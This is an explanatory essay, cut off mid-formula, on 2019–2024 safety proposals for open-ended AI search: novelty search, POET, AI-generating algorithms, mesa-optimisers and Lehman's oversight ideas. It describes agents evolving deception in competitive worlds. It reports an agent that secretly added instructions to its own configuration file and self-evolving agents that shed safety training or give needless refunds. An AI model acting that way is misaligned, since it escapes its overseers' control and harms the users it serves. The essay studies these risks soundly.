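# Control and creativity in early safety proposals for open-ended AI, 2019 to 2024

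## What is open-ended AI, and who first wrote about its safety?

Open-ended AI is the study and construction of systems that keep producing new and surprising results without a fixed final goal. These results, generally called artefacts, may be robot gaits, computer programs, game worlds or other AI systems. Researchers have worked on such systems since the early 1990s, mostly within artificial life, a field that builds simulated organisms and ecologies. Interest spread to mainstream AI in the late 2010s, when some researchers who build open-ended systems began to present them as a route to general intelligence. These researchers also wrote the first papers on how to keep such systems safe.

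*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes open-ended search from directed search, the method used in most machine learning. In directed search, an engineer writes down a formal objective, such as the accuracy of an image classifier, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to raise the score. In open-ended search, the engineer sets up the conditions for a creative process, often a population of candidates that vary and reproduce, and hopes that some of its many products will be complex or intelligent.

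Biological evolution is the model for the whole field. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe life on Earth as one run of a single algorithm that has continued for several billion years. The process has no goal of producing wings or brains. Organisms that survive and reproduce leave descendants, and each new kind of organism changes what can live next. Giraffes, for example, could not exist before trees. Human intelligence is one of many products of this process. As of 2017, no artificial system had come near this. In Tierra, an early simulation, self-copying programs competed for computer time, and parasites evolved, followed by immunity to them. But Tierra and similar worlds all struggled to keep producing anything new.

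### Novelty, niches and a pass mark

The case for searching without a goal starts from a way that goal-directed search can fail. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score leads away from the solution. A woven finger trap is an example, because it tightens when one pulls, and the way out is to push the fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. On a deceptive problem, an algorithm that follows the score gets stuck at a local optimum, where every small change looks worse. Along the way it discards stepping stones, which are artefacts of little value in themselves that make a later, valuable one reachable. For an ambitious goal, nobody knows in advance which artefacts will be stepping stones.

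Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, drops the goal and rewards difference alone. The program keeps an archive, a permanent record of past artefacts whose behaviour was unusual when they first appeared. It describes each new candidate by what the candidate does (where a robot ends up, say) and computes how thinly visited that region of behaviour is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of candidate x in the archive and the current population, so ρ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. Candidates with a high ρ reproduce, and those above a set threshold enter the archive. With a two-legged robot that cannot yet walk, for example, the program at first rewards falling over in a new way. After a few ways of falling, the robot can only do something new by not falling right away, and eventually it has to walk some distance to count as novel.

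In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search found its way out of mazes full of dead ends in fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal, and its simulated walkers went further. They said the method suits only some problems, those where the score is misleading and where the maze or the robot's body limits how many different behaviours are possible.

Quality diversity, the family of methods that followed, selects for performance as well as novelty by keeping the best artefact in each of many niches. The best-known member is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The features form a grid, which serves as the archive, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with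 that height and weight. The program picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of its robot, and measures the result. The altered robot goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. An altered copy of a tall robot may turn out to be the fastest short one, so a discovery in one niche can improve another. Mouret and Clune report evidence that searching all the cells together in this way finds better robots than searching for each cell separately.

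Both methods eventually run out of interesting solutions. For example, a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk, and any further variations are jitter, which is technically new but useless. Stanley and colleagues expected such systems to produce nothing of interest after a few days, and concluded that a fully open-ended system has to generate new problems along with new solutions.

Soros and Stanley (2014) offered part of the answer in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*. They proposed that, to reproduce, individuals should have to pass a test called a minimal criterion, and that those who pass should not be ranked against one another by score. On Earth, the test is to make a working copy of oneself. In Chromaria, their simulated world, a coloured creature has to find a spot whose colours match its own and plant itself there. The criterion is hard to set because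 one that is too trivial gives uninteresting results, and one that is too demanding leaves the search little room.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to two populations at once, mazes and the simulated robots that run them. Each robot had to solve at least one maze, and each maze had to be solvable by at least one robot. The mazes grew more complex and the robots kept solving them, without any archive or measure of novelty.

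### POET: courses and walkers that evolve together

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, combines these ideas in one system. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) described it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*; they worked at Uber AI Labs, the research arm of the ride-hailing company. The program evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate neural network to control the walker on each course. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained controller. From then on the program does three things over and over:

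- It makes new courses by slightly changing old ones, with wider gaps, taller stumps, higher steps or rougher ground. A course may have offspring only once its own controller scores at least 200 on it, which generally means that the walker can reach the end. A new course has to pass a minimal criterion: its starting controller must score between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
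- It trains every controller on its own course.
- At intervals it tries controllers on each other's courses, and wherever a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The number of active courses has a ceiling, and the oldest drop out to make room.

Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's indirect route was necessary. They took three hard courses that POET had both created and solved, and trained new controllers directly on each, five times per course, with the same optimiser that POET uses. Success required a score of 230, but the best scores from direct training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These controllers had learned to move forward and then stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because a fall carried a 100-point penalty. POET's controllers had learned their skills on other courses, in some cases through transfers that no one had planned.

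This result came from a small two-dimensional world, and POET could not create courses outside it. The courses could vary only in gaps, stumps, steps and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents the system's successor, also reports that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

### From walkers to general AI

Clune (2019), who co-wrote the POET paper, drew a much larger conclusion from this line of work. His paper *AI-GAs* contrasts two ways to build general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. In the manual approach, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and eventually have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. The other approach is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which starts out simple and itself learns how to produce general AI. Clune took this approach seriously because learned components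 had repeatedly displaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, most clearly in computer vision, and because evolution had already produced general intelligence from very simple beginnings, though with more computation than any laboratory could match.

An AI-GA would have to search over three things, which Clune calls pillars. The first is the architecture of neural networks, meaning their parts and how those parts connect. Automated search was already finding better image-recognition networks than people had designed. The second is the learning algorithm. An outer search adjusts a network across many tasks until it learns new ones faster, much as evolution shaped brains that then learn within a lifetime. The third is the set of training environments, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune thought this was the hardest and least studied part of the programme, and counted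 POET as a first step.

Clune proposed an open-ended search that lets environments and their solutions multiply, expecting that general AI would eventually appear as the solution to some of the environments. The alternative is to generate environments with a target in view. Clune granted that this may work when the target is close, but he expected it to fail for distant goals. Selecting bacteria by IQ test would not produce intelligence, because every bacterium would score zero. Rewarding engineers for devices that heat food ever faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. He thought the open-ended search was more likely to produce general AI first, but with high uncertainty.

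A practical obstacle to open-ended AI was that a program can measure whether an artefact is different, but defining what makes a difference interesting is much harder. In the early 2020s, researchers began to use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of human text and code, for parts of that task.

Language models were first used to generate variations. Older evolutionary programs altered code more or less at random. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model whose training data included successive revisions of programs, so that it proposed edits a human programmer might make. Combined with MAP-Elites, the model generated hundreds of thousands of working programs that build simulated walking machines, a domain absent from its original training.

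The next step was to use models to judge tasks. *OMNI* (2023) uses a model to pick, from the tasks an agent could learn, those that people would find interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) combines generation and judgement in one loop. A model reads a small batch of related stepping stones from the archive, then writes a new task and the code for its environment. A further check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive to judge whether it is new in a way that matters. Generation and judgement are separate steps because a model can read only part of a large archive at once, and because models are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one.

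### The papers on safety

A handful of early papers address the safety of such systems. Their forerunner is the 2017 essay by Stanley and colleagues, which O'Reilly published for general readers. Stanley and colleagues mostly invite readers to join the field, but in one passage they suggest that it may be easier to create an artificial world where gentle cooperation flourishes than to define human values mathematically.

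Two papers followed in 2019. In the AI-GA essay, Clune, at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, discussed the safety and ethical problems peculiar to algorithms that generate AI. Lehman (2019), also at Uber AI, explained in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* how five standard accident problems from AI safety research arise when an evolutionary algorithm does the designing.

Ecoffet and colleagues then focused on open-ended search itself. In a 2020 paper from Uber, they asked whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe, and treated the tension between control and creativity as the central problem. Clune had by then moved to OpenAI. Four years later, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) formally defined open-endedness in terms of what an observer finds novel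 and learnable. They argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and called for research on safety and open-endedness to proceed together.

Five people wrote the first four papers, and Lehman wrote or co-wrote three of them. They had also invented many of the methods in question. Lehman and Stanley devised novelty search, Clune helped to create MAP-Elites, Soros and Stanley argued for a minimal criterion, and Lehman, Clune and Stanley were three of POET's four authors. None of the DeepMind group worked on the earlier papers, though their paper cites the 2020 one when discussing safety. These writers knew from experience how open-ended systems misbehave. They also advocated building such systems, so one should expect them to offer more ways of making open-ended search safe than reasons not to pursue it.

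Their work leaves three questions: what safeguards they proposed, whether limiting novelty defeats the purpose of a system that exists to produce it, and which of the proposals anyone had carried out by the end of 2026.

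## Why did these researchers think open-ended systems harder to control?

In his 2019 essay on AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), Clune judged them a more dangerous route to general AI than the manual one. Engineers who build an intelligent machine by hand choose each piece and have some idea of what it does. A researcher who runs an AI-GA chooses the starting conditions and then tries to set off a runaway process that ends in something smarter than people. Clune saw four dangers in this approach.

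### Four dangers of generating AI

Clune's largest concern was that success might come without warning. An AI-GA needs several ingredients, such as a good way to generate environments and a good outer search over learning algorithms. If one is missing, a huge amount of computation may produce little of interest, but the same amount could produce general AI once someone supplies the missing ingredient. Clune wrote that the fictional scenario of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find sentient life is far more conceivable in this kind of research than in the manual kind. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a large jump.

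A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, doubted the jump. The commenter thought the computation would keep producing somewhat better learning algorithms until one tried and failed to deceive its developers, which would warn them. Developments up to late 2026 look more like what the commenter described. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how much AI had sped up work at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. This is a marked speed-up, but not an overnight one. Because Anthropic's models did not come from an AI-GA, the estimate is only indirect evidence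 about Clune's scenario.

The usual precedent cited for a sudden jump in abilities is human history, since human abilities grew enormously within a tiny stretch of evolutionary time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal in a lifetime, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in inherited traits carry over to the next generation. An open-ended search can preserve what its agents learn. POET, for example, copied trained controllers from one obstacle course to another, so skills accumulated from the start. Pope's objection is weaker against an AI-GA that imitates evolution closely and makes every new agent learn from scratch.

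Clune also worried about the values of the resulting AI, because someone who sets only the starting conditions has less control over them. Worse, the conditions most likely to produce general AI might also produce the nastiest kind. A researcher who copies evolution might fill a simulated world with agents that compete to survive, where violence, jealousy, deception and cunning can all help an agent survive. The researcher might encourage these traits without intending to or even noticing. If ruthless competition produces general AI faster, or if people merely believe it does, some organisations will have a reason to use it despite the risk.

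This argument about competitive worlds is the most solid part of Clune's case, because it does not depend on the speed of progress. A search keeps whatever passes its test, and deceptive agents often pass. The same reasoning implies that a designer could favour different traits by changing the world. Stanley and colleagues had suggested this in 2017, when they wrote of building a world in which cooperation flourishes.

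Clune was less sure about opacity. He reasoned that people understand a thing better when they can build it, so a hand-built AI should be easier to understand than a very large black box produced by a search. But he granted that researchers already found the small neural networks of 2019 very hard to interpret. Larger ones might be so obscure under either approach that the extra obscurity of an AI-GA would make no difference. He added that safety depends on how well people understand a powerful AI around the time they first produce it, not on what they work out many years later.

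The last danger is that the agents themselves might suffer. Animals suffered on an enormous scale as human intelligence evolved, and Clune saw no good reason to think that complex artificial agents could never feel pain. He asked whether anyone should run an algorithm that causes such suffering if it helps to produce AI, or whether society should ban such research. He knew that many colleagues would find the question fantastical, and he thought that raising it could hurt his career. The question would remain even if designers had perfect control over the agents, because it concerns what people owe to them.

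### Clune's reasons for publishing

Clune's essay called one line of research more dangerous than the alternative, but still asked more people to take it up. He defended this position with three reasons, and reported that very intelligent people had disagreed with him.

Clune believed that technological advances do more good than harm on balance, but he immediately added that this technology is very different and might be the exception. That caveat takes away most of the argument's support, because a good average over past inventions is weak evidence about one that could be far worse than any of them. A few paragraphs later, Clune reasoned in the other direction, comparing the dangers to an asteroid with a 1% chance of ending civilisation, which nobody would dismiss just because most asteroids miss.

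Clune's next reason was that society is better off knowing about this path and its risks than leaving that knowledge with a few experts. That is a good argument for disclosure. POET and the other systems he described were already public, so the essay revealed few technical secrets, and Clune used its safety section to tell a wider audience what might go wrong. But he went well beyond disclosure by arguing for research funding, which a warning does not require. He argued that even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of reaching general AI first should want them funded in proportion to that chance, provided that the benefits of getting there sooner outweigh the risks, and he concluded that they do.

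Finally, he found it hard to imagine society ignoring the path if it was the fastest one, and he struggled to think of any powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they became able to. If it was coming anyway, he reasoned, people should prepare. But he treated the speed of the field as fixed while asking researchers and funders to increase it. Even if someone is bound to build such a system eventually, it matters how much safety research comes first.

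Part of the prediction has since come true. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others as racing to automate AI research. Clune has also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which intends to build AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company launched publicly with $650 million and called this approach the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Clune's forecast that somebody would take this path is hard to treat as independent evidence, because he is now taking it himself.

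After founding the company, Clune restated the case in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He again argued that the benefits outweigh the risks and that self-improving AI is inevitable, but this time he spelled out the benefits, including cures for all diseases, material abundance and personal education for everyone. Any route to superintelligence would bring these benefits, so they do not show that the riskier route is worth taking. He also replaced his argument about informing society with a new one, that open-ended algorithms can find the failures of other AI systems so that developers can fix them. This argument does favor open-ended methods in particular, but it supports using them as testing tools more than using them to produce a superintelligence.

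### Three levels of objectives

Clune's essay described the worry about values in fairly general terms. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues made it more precise by separating three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the search, including safety. The explicit incentives are the selection pressure the designer writes into the search. The agent incentives are what an agent produced by the search pursues, if that agent can itself learn.

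Suppose a designer wants robots that can guide people out of burning buildings, and uses minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes and maze-running robots evolve side by side. The ideal objective is a robot that gets everyone out unharmed, but the explicit incentives require only that robots solve mazes and that mazes be solvable. Neither requirement involves people, so a robot that knocks over everything in its way qualifies as easily as a careful one. The mazes may also evolve into shapes that no building has. AI safety researchers call this mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives a specification problem.

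Suppose that the exits of the evolved mazes are all red. A robot that has learned to seek red things will solve every maze, and the search will not favour a robot that seeks exits instead. In a real building with green exit signs and red fire extinguishers, the red-seeking robot may lead people to an extinguisher. Here the explicit incentive is to reach the exit, but the agent's incentive is to reach red things. Ecoffet and colleagues class this as a robustness problem because it appears when the surroundings change. They point to human hunger, which kept our ancestors fed, whereas in rich countries today obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. The mismatch also makes inspection harder, since an overseer who watches the robot only in mazes with red exits cannot tell whether it is seeking exits or red things.

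Directed search can fail in both ways too, but according to the 2020 paper, the designer of an open-ended search deliberately separates the explicit incentives from the ideal objective. The incentives in directed search are nearly always a direct translation of that objective, whereas in open-ended search they are a guess about which creative forces will produce, among many other things, something the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues call this indirectness and count it among the larger challenges for safety. They liken the designer to the regulator of an economy, an organisation that funds research, or the creator of a multiplayer online game. A regulator, for example, can change the tax on profits or the length of a patent but cannot specify the next invention.

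Ecoffet and colleagues thought that designers might have very little control over an open-ended system, because small changes in the starting conditions can spread through it in ways that nobody can foresee. They also allowed that open-ended searches may have regularities that a designer could exploit. They found mixed evidence in biology. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but releasing cane toads in Australia did great damage to the local ecology and did not solve the problem it was meant to solve.

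The two cases contradict each other less than they seem to. The fox breeders selected individual animals for the trait they wanted, which is directed search applied to something evolution had already made. Releasing the toads changed the conditions in an ecosystem without directing the outcome, which is much closer to what the designer of an open-ended search does. A handful of cases prove little, but these suggest that it may be easier to reshape a product afterwards than to steer the process that makes it.

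### Why the search may produce agents with goals of their own

Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their scheme from earlier work, and the part about agent incentives goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). The red exits also come from that paper's toy example of an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red.

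Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training can produce a neural network that searches in this way, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The programmers write only the training objective, and the network's internal objective is whichever one happened to give good results in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making the internal objective match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want.

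Whether training produces a mesa-optimiser depends partly on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model. Suppose the environment comes in N different versions, each needing its own strategy, and that the training process has a total amount P of optimisation power to spend, measured in bits. It can spend power on tuning the network for each version, or on building a network that applies x bits of search by itself, whenever it meets a new version. Building such a network costs f(x). The best choice is

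x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

The first term is the tuning each version receives, and it shrinks as N grows because the same budget is divided among more versions. The second term does not shrink, because the network runs its search in every version. As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a network that applies 20 bits of search takes 300 of them to build. With 10 versions, pure tuning gives each version 100 bits and the searching network gives 70 + 20 = 90, so pure tuning is better. With 1,000 versions, pure tuning gives each version 1 bit and the searching network gives 0.7 + 20 = 20.7.

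An open-ended search that keeps inventing new environments raises N for as long as it runs. Searching over architectures, the first of Clune's pillars, may also favour compact, general procedures, since the search has to learn one policy for making networks that can cope with every problem. Hubinger and colleagues stress that theirs is a toy model with questionable simplifications, and in 2019 they argued from theory, with no trained system as evidence. But if the argument holds, the most distinctive feature of an AI-GA also makes inner misalignment more likely. To lower the odds of a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's training tasks narrow, which is the opposite of Clune's plan.

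They also note that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem if they could stop mesa-optimisers from arising. Anyone building an AI-GA cannot do this, because Clune hopes the search will produce a system that learns new tasks by its own methods. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, observed that Clune's proposal closely resembles mesa-optimisation, except that the powerful inner optimiser is intended. Shah was sorry to find no ideas in the essay for reducing the risks.

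### Evolution as a case study

Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, to question whether agents should adhere to the incentives of the search at all. They analyse evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, with no mention of intelligence or benefit, yet it produced human beings. Humans' own incentives then drifted away from reproduction. Sexual desire once reliably led to children, but people can now satisfy it while using birth control. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but they also use it to ask where their desires come from and whether they are worth following.

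Ecoffet and colleagues regard this drift as very good. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would do away with art, love, justice and deep thought as inefficient. On their account, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans went beyond the incentive that shaped them. They conclude that it may even be desirable for agents in open-ended search to go beyond their explicit incentives.

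This is hard to reconcile with most work on AI alignment, which tries to write down the right objective and then make sure that an agent keeps to it. Alignment researchers worry about a highly capable agent with a foolish goal, such as one that turns the planet into paperclips although it understands how trivial they are. According to the orthogonality thesis, such an agent is possible because an agent's ability to pursue goals is independent of which goals it pursues. From this, the researchers infer that the objective has to be right in every detail. Ecoffet and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent able to outgrow a poor objective would be less dangerous than one that could not.

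But they judge the departure from the standpoint of the agents that departed. People are pleased to have escaped the demands of reproduction, but if evolution had been a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, that designer would see birth control as a failure. Someone who builds an AI-GA is in that designer's position, and so is the rest of humanity. An artificial agent that went beyond its incentives might come to value things that seem as worthwhile to it as art and justice do to people, and these might leave no room for people.

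Ecoffet and colleagues partly guard against this objection by making beneficial intelligence, rather than reproduction, the ideal objective. By that standard, humans moved away from the explicit incentive and towards the ideal one. But whether they did depends on whose benefit counts. In his recent defence of self-improving AI, Clune writes that humans are causing mass extinction because they do not know how to get what they want without wrecking ecosystems. The arrival of an intelligence that set its own goals has gone very badly for the species that are disappearing, and people would be in the same position beside a superhuman AI.

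The evolution case study is reassuring only if agents that reason about their own values tend to arrive at good ones. Elsewhere, the 2020 paper raises the possibility that if moral realism is true, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively true, capable agents might converge on the same moral judgements as people. The paper treats this as an open question. It also grants fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which implies that an agent could know every moral truth and still not care. The case study therefore shows that an agent can come to reject its explicit incentives, but it gives little reason to expect that the designer will like what the agent adopts instead.

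Others dispute that humans departed from evolution's incentive. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success in evolution's terms because it greatly increased the quantity that evolution rewards. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* objects that it is loose shorthand to say evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, and finds weak evidence in the human case that trained values last. If these objections are right, evolution is a poorer precedent both for inner misalignment and for the happy departure that Ecoffet and colleagues describe. Humans can have succeeded in evolution's terms and still have departed from its incentive, because a species can multiply while many of its members choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the same comparison, say in a footnote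 that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, and they rest their argument on other grounds.

### Different in kind, or only more difficult?

Shah accepted that the problems in the 2020 paper were reasonable ones to work on. But in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, he expected the work to end up looking much like the work needed for general AI built with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. He thought some problems might differ in difficulty, but that the same problems would need solving. He most liked the idea of studying how an environment shapes the agents that grow up in it, because this would help with reinforcement learning too. For example, researchers could study what an environment must be like for agents trained in it to become averse to risk. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted the three levels from schemes designed for machine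 learning in general, which supports his view.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary alignment compares an agent with a fixed objective, which an open-ended system lacks. A fixed reward also makes a system easier to predict, because one can expect it to move towards behaviour that scores well. In an open-ended system, values emerge from the process and can change as it runs.

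The claim that there is no fixed objective needs some qualification, because the rule that drives an open-ended search is often fixed. Novelty search, for instance, uses the same formula throughout, but the behavior it rewards changes. A way of falling over that scores well the first time scores badly once the archive is full of similar falls. Sheth and colleagues are right that the designer learns much less from knowing the rule here than in directed search.

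They draw from this a conclusion about testing. Let h(A) be the harm that an artefact A would do, and let M_t stand for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of the artefact is then

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

and the artefact counts as acceptably safe if this is no greater than some threshold ε. Certification fails when one future artefact stays under the threshold and a later one exceeds it. A safety test would then tell people about the system as it was, and the system would have moved on. As written, the condition uses the observer's estimate at time t for both artefacts, so it covers only dangers that the observer can already see coming. It would be worse if the observer rated a later artefact as safe in advance and discovered the harm only on its arrival.

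Neither case follows from open-endedness alone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability do not by themselves imply misalignment. A program that composes endlessly surprising music could meet both conditions without hurting anyone. Safety tests can also go out of date for systems that are not open-ended. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's computer. The agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

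Research on self-evolving agents, which alter their own memory, tools or underlying model as they work, finds the same pattern in systems with ordinary goals. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents (2025)* describes risks that may be absent at first and appear as an agent evolves. An agent that trains on its own output may lose its safety training and carry out harmful instructions that it used to refuse. A customer-service agent might start giving unnecessary refunds because its memory links refunds with high satisfaction ratings. *Your Agent May Misevolve (2025)* suggests that part of the cause is a growing focus on reaching the goal at the expense of safety constraints. In such cases the trouble comes from pursuing an objective too hard rather than from lacking one. The need to keep testing therefore depends on whether a system keeps changing after release, and open-ended search is only one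 way it can do so.

Much of what Clune feared also fits Shah's description. Clune himself said that opacity is a matter of degree. Competition can lead to deception in any training process that pits agents against each other, though a longer search in stranger worlds gives deception more chances to arise.

Two differences seem more fundamental, because each rules out a standard remedy. First, when a directed search goes wrong for lack of a good objective, the engineer can try to write a better one. In an open-ended search, the designer chooses explicit incentives that do not fully specify the wanted product, so that the search can find stepping stones nobody would have thought to reward. Specifying the product fully would turn it back into directed search. Second, when the aim is to produce general AI or some other capable agent, the search is meant to create an inner optimiser, so the designer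 cannot make it safe by preventing such optimisers from arising. A search for new music or bridge designs can work without any agent that pursues goals, and its designer then has to worry only about what the explicit incentives leave out.

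## What safeguards did the 2019 and 2020 papers propose?

Clune's 2019 essay described the dangers of AI-GAs at some length but covered safeguards in one short paragraph. Clune called it essential to invest in safety research specifically on AI-GAs. He wrote that people who build them should stay in constant contact with AI safety researchers and ideally do safety research themselves. He also wanted each scientist to take precautions so that the work is safe and any resulting AI shares human values, and he wanted scientists to discuss the risks openly, however fantastical they might sound. He named no specific precautions, so scientists who agreed with him would still not know what to change in their experiments.

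Elsewhere in the essay, Clune proposed two technical ideas that bear on safety, though he had other reasons for them. He suggested confining every generated environment to a physics simulator based on the laws of our own world. He expected this to narrow the search and make the agents' skills more useful and easier for people to understand. He also suggested giving the environment generator internet access to build tasks from real photographs, videos and textbooks. He thought an AI trained on such tasks might communicate better with people, but he did not discuss the risk of letting its training system reach the outside world.

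### Lehman's requests to evolutionary computation

Lehman was more concrete. He looked in evolved systems for five accident problems that AI safety researchers had already defined. His running example is a robot that evolves to clean an office. It may knock over a vase on its way to a mess (a negative side effect), or make new messes to clean up (reward hacking, a form of specification gaming). An accurate check of the carpet may be impractical to repeat for every candidate (scalable oversight). The robot may break things while still learning (safe exploration), and it may behave badly in an office unlike the ones it trained in (distributional shift).

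Lehman observed that researchers in evolutionary robotics had seldom faced these problems because they designed their experiments to avoid them. Their simulated worlds contained only walls and whatever the task required, so there was nothing to break. When a reward produced unwanted behavior, the experimenter fixed it and rarely published the failure. Lehman therefore called for test worlds in which harm is possible, such as a maze with deep holes or with fragile valuables along the route. In another proposed test, the environments would change gradually during evolution, and researchers would compare methods by counting catastrophic failures.

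Lehman most often proposed interactive evolution, in which people choose which candidates reproduce. This lets people apply their judgement during the search, not only when they write the reward. But people soon tire of choosing, so Lehman suggested dividing the work among many volunteers or training a surrogate model to predict their choices. If a robot could do damage, people might also have to interrupt it mid-action. A model trained on those interruptions could later block unsafe actions without human help.

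Lehman suspected that safe exploration is impossible without some kind of human oversight. To learn what is unsafe, a system needs an accurate model of the world that marks the catastrophes, labelled examples of every way to cause one, or an overseer who steps in as it learns. Evolution adds another difficulty, because a slightly altered copy of a safe controller may not be safe. Lehman proposed adapting methods that keep changes in behaviour small, on the assumption that large changes more often do harm. However, a designer searching for novelty also hopes for large changes in behaviour.

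Lehman's most original suggestion was to use the creativity of these methods to test other AI systems, since a search for many different ways to do something can also look for many different ways to make a system fail. His main example was *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which ran MAP-Elites with one niche for each category an image classifier could assign and used the classifier's confidence as the score. With a classifier of handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that no person would recognise but that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. With a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, evolved patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11%. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the digit classifier to reject the fooling images,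 but even after many rounds of retraining, evolution found new images that fooled it.

These classifiers dated from the early 2010s. In 2019, Lehman cited later work in which similar images posed hazards for vision systems in real use. He proposed evolving scenarios to stress-test robots in the same way, and reusing POET's obstacle courses to test finished controllers. This was the easiest proposal in the two 2019 papers to put into practice, because the search produces only pictures or obstacle courses and the safety benefit goes to another system. Developers can fix the failures a search finds, but a search that finds none proves little because it may have missed them.

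### Proposals that measure control

Much of the paper that Ecoffet and colleagues presented at the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life lists experiments that an artificial-life laboratory could run. They wanted people to study control in low-stakes systems before any system could produce general AI. Most of the experiments would measure how far anyone can control an open-ended search, and only a few would exert control.

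Ecoffet and colleagues suggested examining existing evidence from biology about what happened when people bred animals or interfered with ecosystems. One breeding experiment, on silver foxes, shows how much control this can take. It began in 1959 with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation, breeders selected only the foxes that showed affection towards an experimenter by whining or wagging their tails, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They could see the trait they wanted in each animal, but someone breeding artificial agents for honesty cannot, because a deceptive agent may behave just like an honest one.

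The foxes' ancestors had already lived in captivity for about 50 years, as *Human Social Evolution* notes, and farmers had been selecting them for fur and, unintentionally, for the ability to breed in cages. The tame foxes developed floppy ears and curly tails, which are typical of domestic animals. But *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that traits of this kind also appeared in a line of foxes bred for aggression. If life in a cage caused part of the change, the breeders' rule was not the only selection pressure. The designer of an artificial world should likewise expect it to favour traits that the written incentives don't cover.

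Ecoffet and colleagues cited cane toads and the "killer bees" that came from an attempt to increase honey production as examples of failure, and drew a lesson of humility from both. They also proposed studying how human morality evolved, and how communities such as computer security and biodefence decide which discoveries to publish. These studies would succeed if they found regularities, such as kinds of intervention that tend to work. But biology offers only one example of open-endedness, and Ecoffet and colleagues warned that nobody knows how well lessons from human institutions apply to a computer search.

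Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running an open-ended search for a fixed time, copying its complete state several times, and letting each copy continue with a different random seed, the number that determines all later chance events. Researchers would then measure how much the copies come to differ. This is a version of a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould that researchers can carry out, because a computer search can be run again. Gould argued that if the history of life started over, human-level intelligence would probably not appear, and the evidence on that is still mixed.

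The proposal leaves the measure open. A simple one would compare two averages. Let D₀ be the average difference between the final artefacts of runs that start from scratch with different seeds, and let D(t) be the same average for copies that split at time t. The ratio

D(t) / D₀

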